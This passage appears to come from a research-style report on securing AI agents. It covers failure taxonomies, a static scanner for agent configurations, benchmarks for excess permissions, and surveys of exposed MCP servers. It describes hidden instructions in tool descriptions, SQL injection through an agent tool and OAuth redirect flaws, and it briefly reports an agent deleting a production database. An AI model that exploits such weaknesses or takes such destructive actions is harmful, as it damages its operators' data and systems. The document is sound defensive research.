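The GitHub data show the same effect on a larger scale. Li and colleagues put 771 failures in one cell of their grid, for actions that went wrong during execution. Of these, 61% came from outside the agent and 39% from the agent itself. Without this breakdown by source, all 771 could look like the agent's mistakes.

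Classifying failures by symptom can also group events that need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. Both could be recorded as collisions with similar injuries.

Classifying failures by root cause can reduce the apparent number of tool failures. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, assigns a sandbox escape to an attack category if an attacker caused it, and reserves tool misuse for errors in carrying out a reasonable plan. This rule is sensible for studying attacks, but it excludes from the tool category some escapes that a badly configured sandbox made possible. The review also finds that existing benchmarks mostly test external risks, such as malicious instructions,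 and provide less coverage of risks that arise within the agent.

### Judging a taxonomy

A taxonomy should cover new cases as well as those used to build it. To test this, *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* applied its finished categories to 69 failures from 12 later studies, and 68 fitted. However, the taxonomy includes general labels for cases whose details are unclear, which can make a high fit rate easier to reach. One of these labels covered 6.4% of the GitHub failures. The later failures also all came from research papers, so the test gives little evidence of how well the taxonomy fits new bug reports.

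Distinct categories matter most when counting failures. Li and colleagues wrote rules for borderline cases, such as classing the choice of a wrong tool in a plan as a planning failure and malformed arguments passed to the right tool as an execution failure. OWASP's entries overlap more, since one leaked credential could involve identity abuse, tool misuse and a compromised supplier. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, where a designer should consider all three. But counts of incidents by entry would depend on each coder's preference, unless the coders recorded every entry that applied.

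Agreement between coders shows whether such rules work in practice. In a pilot for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers then refined their rules, and a second person trained on separate cases before labelling 150 GitHub failures and 80 records from papers without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across the four labels. This is stronger evidence than having coders relabel cases they have already discussed, though the coders still disagreed a fair amount. OWASP's launch post and Microsoft's two announcements report no comparable test.

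A label should help somebody choose a repair. Li and colleagues examined 50 failed actions and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of the 17 had a source outside the agent, and all ten were fixed outside it. Of the seven attributed to the agent, developers fixed four in the agent itself and three by changing the configuration, framework or documentation. Seventeen cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but those three suggest that changing the system around an agent can sometimes correct a fault in its behaviour. Replit's main repair, separating databases, was of this kind. The label "insufficient isolation" points to that repair more directly than "rogue", which draws attention to the model.

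## How a scanner finds unsafe settings before an agent runs

Replit separated its databases only after an agent had deleted one. A scanner can find some weaknesses like this before an agent runs, because it only needs to read the agent's code and settings. It reports a finding each time a file matches one of its rules.

Agent Audit, the scanner that Zhang and colleagues built, is free and mainly covers agents written in Python. It sorts files by type and sends them to four scanners, which run in parallel:

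- The *Python scanner* follows data through the code and looks for places where user input enters the agent's instructions.
- The *secret scanner* looks for passwords, keys and other credentials.
- The *MCP scanner* reads the declarations of MCP servers.
- The *privilege scanner* looks for code and scripts that give the agent extensive rights over the computer.

A rule engine then maps 73 types of match onto 57 rules, merges duplicates and gives each finding a confidence score. The rules cover all ten OWASP categories. General-purpose scanners such as Bandit and Semgrep recognise many dangerous code patterns, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these scanners don't treat a language model's output as untrusted input. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, so developers can run it on every change.

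### Following data to a dangerous operation

Suppose the shop replaces the orders package with its own tool:

```python
@tool
def find_order(order_id: str):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_id
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The function joins the order number to a database query and runs the result. If a customer gives the number as `1182 OR TRUE` and the model passes it on, the database returns every customer's orders. Agent Audit finds such paths through taint analysis, which has four steps:

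1. It marks values that an outsider or the model could influence as sources. All function parameters count, including `order_id`.
2. It builds a graph of how values move between variables. Here `order_id` flows into `query`.
3. It checks for sanitisation, meaning code that should make the input safe.
4. It searches the graph for a path from a source to a sink, which is a dangerous operation such as running a command or a database query. Here `query` reaches `cursor.execute`, so the scanner reports a finding.

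The usual repair is to send the order number separately from the query:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))
```

The database then treats whatever the customer wrote as a value to look up and never as part of the command.

Agent Audit traces data only within one function. If `find_order` passed its query to a helper that ran it, the scanner would not trace the query from one function to the other. It could still flag the helper, because it counts the helper's own parameter as a source, but it would treat the helper as ordinary code and give the finding a lower score.

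### From score to tier

The scanner gives a data-flow finding a starting score of 0.90 if it lies in a function that the model can call as a tool, and 0.55 if it lies in any other function. If the data is sanitised, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20. It then assigns the finding to one of four tiers: BLOCK from 0.92, WARN from 0.60, INFO from 0.30 and SUPPRESSED below that.

| Where the data reaches a sink | Score | Tier |
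|---|---:|---|
| Tool function, no sanitisation | 0.90 | WARN |
| Ordinary function, no sanitisation | 0.55 | INFO |
| Tool function, sanitised | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | SUPPRESSED |
| Ordinary function, sanitised | 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11 | SUPPRESSED |

The scanner therefore gives the unsafe version of `find_order` a warning, and the repaired version no longer appears in the results. Moving the unsafe version's database call into a helper function would lower the finding from WARN to INFO, although the code would be just as dangerous.

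None of these scores reaches BLOCK. More than 20 other adjustments can change a score, for example when the code belongs to a test. Nian and colleagues report a scan of six open-source projects in which 134 of 617 findings were in the highest tier.

Zhang and colleagues tuned the thresholds by trial rather than deriving them from a formal model, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that the finding is correct 90% of the time. The factor for sanitisation is also crude. It applies to Python's `isinstance()`, which checks a value's type, and the published rule would suppress the finding whether the code checks that an order number is an integer or that it is a string. Only the integer check makes the query safe, because `1182 OR TRUE` is also a string.

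### Secrets, server settings and privileges

The secret scanner begins with more than 40 text patterns, such as the prefixes that companies put on their access keys. It then tries to discard placeholders by measuring Shannon entropy, which is higher the more varied a string's characters are:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the string made up of character *i*. The string `xxxxxxxx` has an entropy of 0 bits per character. The shop's password, `blue-kettle-42`, has 3.04 bits, and a string of the same length with no repeated characters would have 3.81. Entropy works well for randomly generated keys, but less well for passwords that people choose. The common placeholder `changeme` has 2.75 bits, so a cut-off that removes it nearly removes the shop's real password too. Finally, the scanner lowers its confidence for files that contain tests or examples.

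The MCP scanner reads nine configuration formats as structured data, so it can tell that a value is, for example, an environment variable of a particular server. Seven of its rules cover the settings themselves:

- overly broad file access
- servers from unverified sources
- exposed sensitive variables
- missing sandboxes
- missing authentication
- problems in a tool's input schema
- an excessive number of servers

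Four more cover attacks through the supply chain, such as a tool that imitates another server's tool or a description that contains hidden instructions.

Tool descriptions often aren't in the settings file, so Agent Audit has a separate command that connects to a running server and reads them without calling any tools. The project's website, *Security linting for AI agents*, describes this inspection as read-only, but its example starts the server with `npx`, which runs the package's code on the user's machine. Anyone who suspects a package is malicious should therefore inspect it only inside a sandbox.

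The privilege scanner's five rules concern the operating system. They cover background processes with raised privileges, administrator commands that need no password, a Linux capability that gives a process wide control of the system, access to the system's credential store, and programs started outside a sandbox.

#### The support agent's settings

Applying the published rules by hand to the shop's original configuration gives roughly the results below, although the software itself might respond differently.

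| Setting | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `DB_PASSWORD` with its value | Finding | A server declaration exposes a sensitive variable |
| `REFUND_KEY` as a reference | No finding, if the rule recognises references | The file does not contain the key |
| The two server packages | Findings for both | Unverified source; no sandbox |
| No version for the orders package | No separate finding | None of the rules that the paper names covers open versions |
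| `Bash(*)` | Probably no finding | None of the named rules covers Claude Code's preapprovals |

The scan would correctly report the readable password, but it could miss the broadest permission in the file and give the pinned refunds server the same warnings as the unpinned orders server. An empty report means only that nothing matched the scanner's rules.

### How well does it work?

Two measures describe a scanner's accuracy. Recall is the share of real problems that it finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real problems. Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 code samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms:

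- Recall = 40 / 42 = 95.2%
- Precision = 40 / (40 + 6) = 87.0%

The F1 score combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.909 here.

| Scanner | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 | 23.8% | 100% |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 | 29.7% | 100% |

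All six false alarms came from rules on MCP settings that flagged safe patterns. Agent Audit missed a background process and a credential in a text document. The paper lists a rule for background processes but says the tool missed this one because the rule was not implemented, so the rule count somewhat overstates what the tool covers.

Bandit's row adds up to 37 vulnerabilities instead of 42. If Bandit found 11 of the full 42, its recall would be 26.2%. The website lists a recall of 94.6%, or 35 out of 37, for a version of Agent Audit with fewer rules. Bandit's figures may therefore come from an earlier, smaller edition of the test, though Zhang and colleagues do not say so. The discrepancy does not affect the ranking.

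A more serious limitation is that Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the test, so the test naturally includes the kinds of problem they designed the scanner to find. Its 42 vulnerabilities include ten that concern MCP settings, of which Semgrep found none, and twelve that concern credentials, of which it found one. If these groups don't overlap, Semgrep found 9 of the other 20, so its disadvantage on those is much smaller than the overall figures suggest.

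*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) also reports low recall for established scanners, which found 14–25% of a different set of agent vulnerabilities. The paper likewise introduces both the test and a tool that does better on it. But this tool adds rules for agents to existing scanners without changing the scanners themselves, which suggests that the low recall comes largely from missing rules that other developers could also write.

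### Does a permission exceed the task?

A scanner can use a rule to find passwords in a file because they look much the same whatever the agent does. Excess permissions are harder to find because they depend on the agent's job. An agent that looks up orders does not need the right to delete customer records, but one that handles customers' requests to erase their data does, and the settings file can be identical in both cases. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) makes a similar point about code, using three agent tools that contain the same command-execution operation but with different security implications.

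A scanner therefore needs a description of the task as well as the settings, and a way to decide what the task requires. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well methods make this decision on 1,187 agent configurations with 6,734 declared capabilities. For each capability, a method had to decide from the stated task or role whether the agent needed it.

The study compared two ways to find capabilities that a task does not need. The first was to apply five fixed rules that compare words in the task with words in the capabilities. One rule, for example, flags a capability whose subject does not appear in the task. These rules are simpler than Agent Audit's, so the results do not measure that tool's performance. The second was to ask a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, which capabilities the task needed. The baseline was to flag every capability.

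| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag everything | 0.430 | 1.000 | 0.601 |
| Five rules combined | 0.511 | 0.910 | 0.654 |
| Language-model judge | 0.594 | 0.839 | 0.695 |

The judge did better than the rules, and the rules did better than flagging everything, both by small margins. On the 1,182 configurations that both the judge and the rules could score, the judge led by 0.048 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.074). About 40% of the judge's findings were false alarms. Some single rules were more precise but found almost nothing. For example, 81% of the privilege escalation rule's findings were correct, but it found only 1% of the excess.

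#### What the labels are worth

To score a method, somebody has to know which capabilities are really excessive. Zhao and colleagues used six sources of configurations and established this in different ways:

| Source | How a capability counted as excess | Share excess | F1: flag everything | F1: rules | F1: judge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| n8n (automated workflows) | Two other models agreed | 8.4% | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
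| CrewAI (teams of agents) | Two other models agreed | 24.1% | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| SWE-agent (coding agent) | The agent did not use it in a recorded run | 40.2% | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| MCP servers | Two other models agreed | 48.5% | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| InjecAgent (attack tests) | It was the attacker's tool in the test case | 60.0% | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| Synthetic | The researchers added it | 61.7% | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

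The judge scored near-perfectly only on the two sources at the bottom, where high scores are weak evidence of its ability. InjecAgent's configurations always list the needed tool first, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest, without reading any names, scored a perfect 1.000. In the synthetic source, superficial features of the text reveal which capabilities were added.

The SWE-agent labels have a different weakness, because an agent may need a capability it did not use. The shop's agent, for example, would not use its refund tool in a conversation about delivery times, but it needs the tool for other customers. Among the MCP servers, the size of the judge's lead over the baseline depends largely on one server with 622 capabilities.

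On the remaining two sources, n8n and CrewAI, the methods still did better than flagging everything after the researchers' checks. But the two labelling models agreed least on these sources, with a kappa of about 0.5. On n8n, the judge did worse than the combined rules, and the rule that compares subjects, used alone, did better than both (0.514). The evidence therefore does not support replacing rules with a language model everywhere.

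The judge had to be a model that had not helped create the labels. A capability counted as excess only if both labelling models flagged it, so either of them would automatically have had 100% recall as the judge.

The evaluation also had a fault similar to the broken tool connections described earlier. In five cases, the judge's answer contained a capability name that did not exactly match the one in the configuration, for example because the original had an extra space. The researchers' program discarded the whole answer and recorded that the judge had flagged nothing. One of the five was the server with 622 capabilities. Excluding these cases raised the judge's F1 score from 0.659 to 0.695 and reversed the conclusion that it was no better than the rules.

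#### Why rare excess makes false alarms costly

Suppose a scanner finds 90% of excess capabilities and wrongly flags 10% of the needed ones. Its precision depends on how common excess is:

| | Synthetic source | n8n |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excess capabilities | 111 | 46 |
| Needed capabilities | 69 | 504 |
| Correct findings (90% of excess) | about 100 | about 41 |
| False alarms (10% of needed) | about 7 | about 50 |
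| Precision | 94% | 45% |

The scanner tells the two kinds apart equally well in both columns, but more than half of its findings on n8n are wrong because n8n has so many needed capabilities that it can flag by mistake. Acting on a false alarm removes something the agent needs, and developers who see many false alarms may stop reading the reports. For the same reason, Agent Audit's precision of 87% is a limited guide to how it would perform on ordinary projects, since the 22 samples it was tested on contain 42 vulnerabilities.

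Combining fixed code analysis with a language model may help. *ACaM* (2026) describes a system that works out what an agent's components can do. Code analysis answers every question it can, and the model handles only the rest. The model cannot weaken anything the code analysis has established. This prevents errors in which the model overrides a plain fact, but questions about whether a task really needs a capability are mostly left to the model.

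### What a check before the run cannot see

A settings file shows which credential an agent has but not what the credential allows. A secret scan might have found the token in PocketOS's files, but it would not have shown that the token could delete production volumes. A scanner can report the shop's database password but not which permissions the account has. Somebody has to query the database to find those out.

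Approval steps can also be missing from the record. The configurations in CatchBench have no field for them, so Zhao and colleagues could not fully check whether an agent could act without a person's consent.

A scan checks files as they are when it runs, so it misses later changes to unpinned packages and remote servers. Agent Audit can compare a server with a saved baseline, but it detects a difference only when someone runs it again. *ACaM* excludes three kinds of code from its analysis: code that modifies itself after deployment, remote components whose code is unavailable, and code that hides its behaviour or assembles itself while running.

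Some failures depend on data that exist only during the run. The line of code behind the mistaken €40 refund contained no secret and no dangerous operation, and no general rule could flag its default value of 0 without also flagging thousands of harmless defaults. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) shows that a scanner can still catch some of these failures by looking for loops in which an agent could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. The missing limit is visible in the code, even though the number of repetitions depends on the data.

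Checks made while the agent runs can use the actual values. Aegis, the program that performs the 8.3-millisecond check reported by Nian and colleagues, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It might still have approved the mistaken refund, as the staff member did, unless it also compared the request with earlier payments.

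## What large scans have found

Researchers have run scanners on thousands of public projects to learn how common unsafe settings are. Some scans read the configuration files in code repositories, and others contact MCP servers over the internet. Published rates range from under 7% to over 90%, largely because researchers counted different things in different groups of projects.

### Settings in public repositories

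Kapner and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, scanned public GitHub repositories in September 2026. They looked for projects with agent components through GitHub's topic labels, mentions of configuration files in project descriptions, 30 curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They then reduced 9,295 candidates to 3,171:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---:|---:|
| No agent component found | 3,065 | 6,230 |
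| Only instruction files | 1,633 | 4,597 |
| One type of component and fewer than five skills | 1,322 | 3,275 |
| Duplicate or derived copy | 65 | 3,210 |
| Download or scan failed | 22 | 3,188 |
| Removed in a later pass | 17 | 3,171 |

Of these, 2,660 are setups, which combine at least two types of component. The shop's repository would count as a setup because it has both permission settings and server declarations. The other 511 are skill collections, which contain at least five skills and nothing else except instruction files.

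This selection favours projects whose owners advertise their agent tooling, and it leaves out the smallest ones. Private company settings may be quite different. Each rule is also more likely to find a match in a large repository. Kapner and colleagues therefore report percentages for these repositories only and give no confidence intervals for agent projects in general.

Their main results cover six types of finding. The last column gives the rate among setups that have the relevant component at all.

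| Finding | Setups | Share of all 2,660 | Share of setups with the component |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of 1,063 |
| Broad permission to run commands, in the settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of 533 |
| Broad tool preapproval, in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of 1,988 |
| Subagent without a description | 22 | 0.8% | 2.8% of 773 |
| Skill without the standard header | 60 | 2.3% | 3.0% of 1,988 |
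| Skill header without a description | 4 | 0.2% | 0.2% of 1,988 |

The first three are security exposures, and 409 setups (15.4%) have at least one of them. The other three are formatting mistakes, which can still matter. Claude Code skips a subagent that has no description, so if the shop had assigned refund checks to one, those checks would never happen.

The 9.8% figure for unpinned packages is low partly because most setups declare no MCP servers and therefore cannot have an unpinned one. The 24.5% figure is more relevant to a team that uses MCP.

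The shop's original configuration had both an unpinned package and a broad preapproval, a combination that is rare in the sample. Broad preapprovals of either kind occur in 165 setups and unpinned packages in 260, which adds up to 425. Since only 409 setups have any of these exposures, 16 must have both (0.6% of the sample).

### From 678 flagged setups to 475

The researchers' scanner, harness-eval, originally had 31 candidate rules, which together flagged 678 setups, or about a quarter. The reported total for all six types of finding is 475. Three steps account for the difference:

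| Stage | Setups flagged | Share | Removed at this stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 31 rules | 678 | 25.5% | – |
| Only the six selected rules | 503 | 18.9% | 175 |
| After correcting an error about the `find` command | 488 | 18.3% | 15 |
| After reviewing the context of each finding | 475 | 17.9% | 13 |

The choice of rules removed 175 of the 203 setups, or 86%. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps, because one setup can match several rules.

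To be selected, a rule needed at least 50 findings that a second program could check, and the two programs had to agree on at least 97% of them. At least 80% of the rule's cases also had to pass the review of context. These thresholds favour problems that are common and easy to verify, so the 17.9% excludes serious problems that are too rare to produce 50 findings. Kapner and colleagues also chose the rules using the same repositories they report results for, and they have not tested the selection on new ones.

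Adding one more rule could have raised the total. A separate check, outside the 31 rules, looked for references to files that do not exist and flagged 33.1% of setups on its own. An automated classification of 112 of its alerts found 49 dead references, 21 wrong paths to real files, and 42 references to files that the agent was supposed to create. Including this check would have made the total at least 33.1%, with many false alarms.

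The review of context made much less difference. It removed, for example, unpinned packages that appeared only in test files or templates, or that came from the project itself. Some of these decisions were debatable. The total would have been 474 setups if the researchers had rejected every disputed case and 488 if they had accepted them all.

### An error that the scanner and its audit shared

The `find` command searches for files, but with the `-exec` option it also runs another command on each file it finds. The scanner therefore treated a preapproval for `find` with any arguments as permission to run almost any command. Claude Code applies the rule more narrowly. According to Anthropic's documentation, it still prompts the user for permission before running `find` with an action such as `-delete`.

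The second program was meant to catch mistakes in the scanner. It downloaded the flagged repositories again, applied the same rules with separately written code, and confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings it could check (98.7%). But the researchers had misunderstood what `find` permissions allow when they wrote both programs, so the second repeated the scanner's error. They discovered the error when they compared their definitions with Claude Code's documentation.

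The correction removed 62 findings. It lowered the overall total by only 15 setups, but it removed 16 of the 83 repositories (19%) in the category of broad permissions in the settings. Kapner and colleagues have not exhaustively tested the other permission patterns, so similar errors may remain. The scanner can also miss real problems, because its rules leave out some build tools and Git permissions that can run code.

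### Easy and disputed cases

One of the researchers also judged the findings by hand, counting all matches of one rule in one repository as a single case. These verdicts matched the study's labels in 93.3% of 743 cases. The kappa of 0.76 indicates fairly strong agreement beyond chance, but most of the agreement comes from cases that nobody had reason to dispute.

A case counted as disputed if the second program did not confirm it, if its matches were all of an excluded kind such as test files, or if the verdict depended on the owner's intentions. A language model, Claude Fable 5.1, then decided whether each disputed case was a defect. It agreed with the human verdict on 70.7% of the 157 disputed cases that had one, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.23.

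Agreement on 93.3% of the 743 cases means 693 matches. Of these, 111 were among the 157 disputed cases and 582 were among the 586 undisputed cases, so agreement was about 71% on the disputed cases and 99.3% on the rest. The kappa of 0.23 on the disputed cases implies that chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement there, which suggests little shared understanding of what counts as a defect.

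This weakness hardly affects the total of 475, since most disputed cases fall outside the six rules. It matters more for rules that depend on intent. In 71 cases, for example, a repository gave different instructions to different coding assistants. The model classified 29 of these as defects, though a team may well want such differences. The human verdicts don't settle the matter either, because they come from one person who knew the scanner well, and nobody asked the repositories' owners.

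Human reviewers checked only the cases that the scanner had flagged, so the number of exposures the scanner missed is unknown. The true rate could be higher or lower than 15.4%.

### How to survey servers on the internet

A repository scan also cannot tell whether anyone runs the settings it finds. Surveys of remote MCP servers contact running systems, usually in four stages:

1. *Candidates.* The researchers collect addresses that might belong to MCP servers, for example from search engines that index machines on the internet.
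2. *Confirmation.* They send `initialize`, the message that opens an MCP session, and keep an address only if the reply has the right form.
3. *Authentication.* They check whether the server lets a stranger list or call its tools, and if not, what kind of credential it requires.
4. *Limited testing.* They probe some of the servers for further weaknesses without causing damage.

According to the Model Context Protocol Blog's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate*, the new version of the protocol removes this opening exchange, so future surveys will need another way to confirm a server. The vendor Descope (2025), in a guide to MCP authorization that has since been updated, calls the July 2026 revision the most significant change to the authorization rules so far. Both surveys described below collected their data before the revision took effect.

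### Eight thousand servers in May 2026

The larger of the two, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), collected 28,715 candidate addresses from the search engines FOFA and Shodan. Of these, 7,973 (28%) responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found one that was not an MCP server, so this method of identifying servers seems reliable.

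| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A static token or key stays the same, like a password. OAuth is a standard that lets a user log in to a service and grant an application access to their account without giving it the password. It suits servers with many users because each person can approve access to their own account and later withdraw it.

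The shares are percentages of addresses, and one operator can run many addresses. When Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they set aside 387 as duplicates or copies of the same deployment. Another 32 required no login. In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported a single address with 177 MCP services and a group of 319 deployments with identical tools. One operator's decision to leave out a login could therefore be counted hundreds of times.

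#### A login can have flaws too

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers from start to finish and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common flaw concerned the return address, which the agent's application gives the server when it registers. In a normal OAuth login, the user logs in and approves the access, and the server sends a one-time code to that address. The application then exchanges the code for an access token.

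On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register an application with any return address. An attacker could register their own address and send a user the resulting login link. If the user approved, the server would send a code to the attacker, who could exchange it for access to the user's account. On 81 servers, an attacker who intercepted someone else's code might also have been able to use it, because the server did not require a check that ties a code to the application that requested it.

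Every tested server had a flaw, but this finding does not extend to all servers with OAuth. The researchers chose only servers that let applications register automatically, a feature that the most common flaw depends on. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, and these servers may well be better protected.

### A smaller survey in July 2026

*Exposed by Design*, a study by an independent researcher, drew on eleven sources, including directories of MCP servers, package registries and public records of web certificates. Four runs between 15 and 24 July confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers. Many appeared more than once, so there were about 640 different servers in total. The researcher then audited 414 of them with 34 test modules and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers.

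The survey's best-known figure is that 380 of the 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a token or key, although the paper's discussion calls this figure the rate of unauthenticated servers. In the only run with a separate count of unauthenticated servers, 106 of 464 (22.8%) let anyone call their tools without a credential.

Applying the same two definitions to both surveys gives a different picture from the headlines:

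| | May survey | July survey |
|---|---:|---:|
| No OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No authentication of any kind | 40.6% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

The July servers look worse on the first measure and better on the second, so the definition explains only part of the gap. The choice of servers to audit probably explains another part. *Exposed by Design* left out servers that rejected the opening messages, including those that responded with an authentication error. An audit that does this will miss many of the best-protected servers, although some of the 414 use tokens or OAuth, presumably because a server can answer the opening messages without a login and require one only for tool calls.

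The May data show how strong this effect can be. Of the 7,973 servers surveyed, 5,545 (69.5%) had no OAuth. If the survey had missed four fifths of the 2,428 servers with OAuth and no others, about 490 of them would have remained, and the share without OAuth would have risen to about 92%. A difference this large can therefore arise without servers becoming less secure, although this calculation does not prove that the July audit missed servers in the same proportion.

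The sources differ as well. FOFA and Shodan index machines that anyone can reach directly, while the July survey also included servers that their owners had listed in directories for others to use. Neither approach finds servers inside company networks.

Scan results also depend on timing, because many servers are short-lived. Of the 464 servers in the July survey's third run, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. The paper suggests that developers put servers online briefly for testing, or run them on laptops that lose their connection. Servers with a critical rating disappeared less often (9 of 41, or 22%). A disappearance does not show that anyone fixed a problem, since the same software may return at another address.

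Raw totals are even harder to compare. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) cited the security company Bitsight's count of roughly 1,000 exposed servers without authorization. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* later reported a scan that found 1,862. MCP has spread since then, but scans have also become better at finding servers. Censys counted 12,520 services of all kinds on 28 April 2026, four days after it began looking, and over 21,000 by 6 May. Operators are unlikely to have set up more than 8,000 new services in those eight days.

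### The same question asked of source code

A third method, searching source code for text patterns without contacting any servers, gives a much lower rate. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the public MCP registry, a catalogue in which anyone can list a server, and scanned the source code of 14,353 of its 21,643 servers. In 9.57% of the servers, the scan found signs that the code accepts network connections without authentication.

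Kraishan also checked 42 of these findings by hand and judged 30 to be correct. Multiplying the observed rate by this precision gives the corrected rate:

9.57% × 30 / 42 = 6.8%

The corrected rate excludes estimated false alarms but does not account for cases the patterns missed, so Kraishan treats it as a lower bound. Its denominator also differs from that of the live-server surveys, which include only servers that a stranger can reach. Many registry entries are packages that users run on their own computers, where strangers cannot reach them and a login is often unnecessary. Code also may not show how a server is deployed, since an operator may put a login in front of a server whose own code has none.

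The registry's history shows changes over time that cannot be seen in files or in a single visit to a server. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had at some point changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers, for example by rewriting a description. In 370 cases (4.2%), the remote server's address moved to a different host under the same registry name. Pinning a package version does not protect against this. The registry does not record the tools themselves, so it would not show a change in what a tool does.

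Servers with such silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding in their code. Project size may explain some of this association, because larger projects probably change more often and give the scanner more code to match. Kraishan did indeed find that larger code bases were more likely to have serious findings. A server's number of stars on GitHub was only weakly related to its security.

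### Open on purpose or by mistake

An open server does not violate the Model Context Protocol, because authorization is optional under the specification, and local servers should get credentials from their environment instead. Some remote servers, such as those that report the weather or publish news, need a login no more than an ordinary website does, and requiring one would defeat their purpose. These servers have no flaw under the test of whether another configuration would reduce harm and still allow the task.

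The risk depends on which tools a stranger can use. Censys sorted services by the names of their tools, without running the tools. It found 388 services for news and media and 411 for financial trading, most of which only provide data such as share prices. It also found 1,056 services that offer database queries and 687 that offer control over a computer. About 90 servers had tools with names such as `run_command` or `execute_command`.

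A tool's name is weak evidence of danger, because outsiders can't tell from it what the tool actually exposes. One server that Censys examined was named "prod-corp-mcp-server" and listed production settings and API keys. None of the data seemed genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was most likely a honeypot (a decoy that attracts attackers) or a test with invented data.

Zhou and colleagues also manually examined a random selection of open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, gave access to a company's customer management system, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had intended the server for internal use and left out authentication by mistake. The researchers don't say how many servers they examined, so their sample doesn't show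 how common such exposures are.

*Exposed by Design* states that 687 tools on its 640 servers could run shell commands without access controls. Censys counted the same number of services for system control, although the two figures are supposed to describe different things in different samples. *Exposed by Design* cites Censys for another number, the total of 21,000 servers. The match may be a coincidence, but the 687 tools should not count as an independent result until somebody repeats the measurement.

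Owners who leave a server open by mistake cannot assume that nobody will find it. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of suspicious internet traffic, reviewed 14 days of logs from a small web host and found that, among the usual probes, unknown parties were systematically looking for MCP servers and AI assistants' configuration files, although the host had neither.

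### What researchers may not test

Calling an open server's tools would show more clearly what the server can do, but it could also delete records, send messages or reveal personal data, so researchers limit their tests. Censys read only the lists of tools, resources and prompts. Zhou and colleagues tested logins with their own accounts and ended each test once they confirmed a weakness. They used no token to reach other people's data, and they tried full account takeovers only in environments they controlled.

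The July audit called some tools with test inputs, but it also relied on indirect signs. One server searched a collection of documents. The test program sent it `' OR 1=1 --`, which works like the `1182 OR TRUE` in the shop's order lookup, and received a much larger response than usual. This indicated that the database had run the text as part of the query. The researcher did not read or keep the documents, and the maintainer has since released a fix.

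Another server had a tool that fetches web addresses. The researcher gave it an internal address from which machines in Amazon's cloud can obtain credentials, and the response took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. *Exposed by Design* takes the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the credentials. However, a connection attempt that timed out could have caused a similar delay. Reading the response would have settled the question but might have exposed the credentials.

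The July audit followed ethical limits that protect server operators. It tested only servers that strangers could reach without logging in, skipped tests that might overload a server, and used at most three simultaneous connections per domain on shared hosting platforms. As a result, it provides little information about well-protected servers or about how many servers would fail under heavy use.

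### Three levels of evidence

The distinction that Kapner and colleagues draw between a declaration, its meaning in a particular application and its use in a deployment helps to compare all of these studies. Each level requires different evidence:

| Example | A setting exists | Software gives it a meaning | A deployment uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preapproved `find` | A settings file contains the rule | Claude Code still asks before `find` deletes files or runs other commands | Someone runs an agent with this file |
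| Session mode that skips permission prompts | A project file selects the mode | Claude Code ignores this choice in project files since version 2.1.257 | The team uses an older version |
| Unpinned package | The declaration names no version | `npx` may fetch a new version or reuse a stored one | The shop's server starts with changed code |
| Server without a login | The server lists its tools to strangers | The server runs a stranger's call | Real data or systems lie behind the tools |

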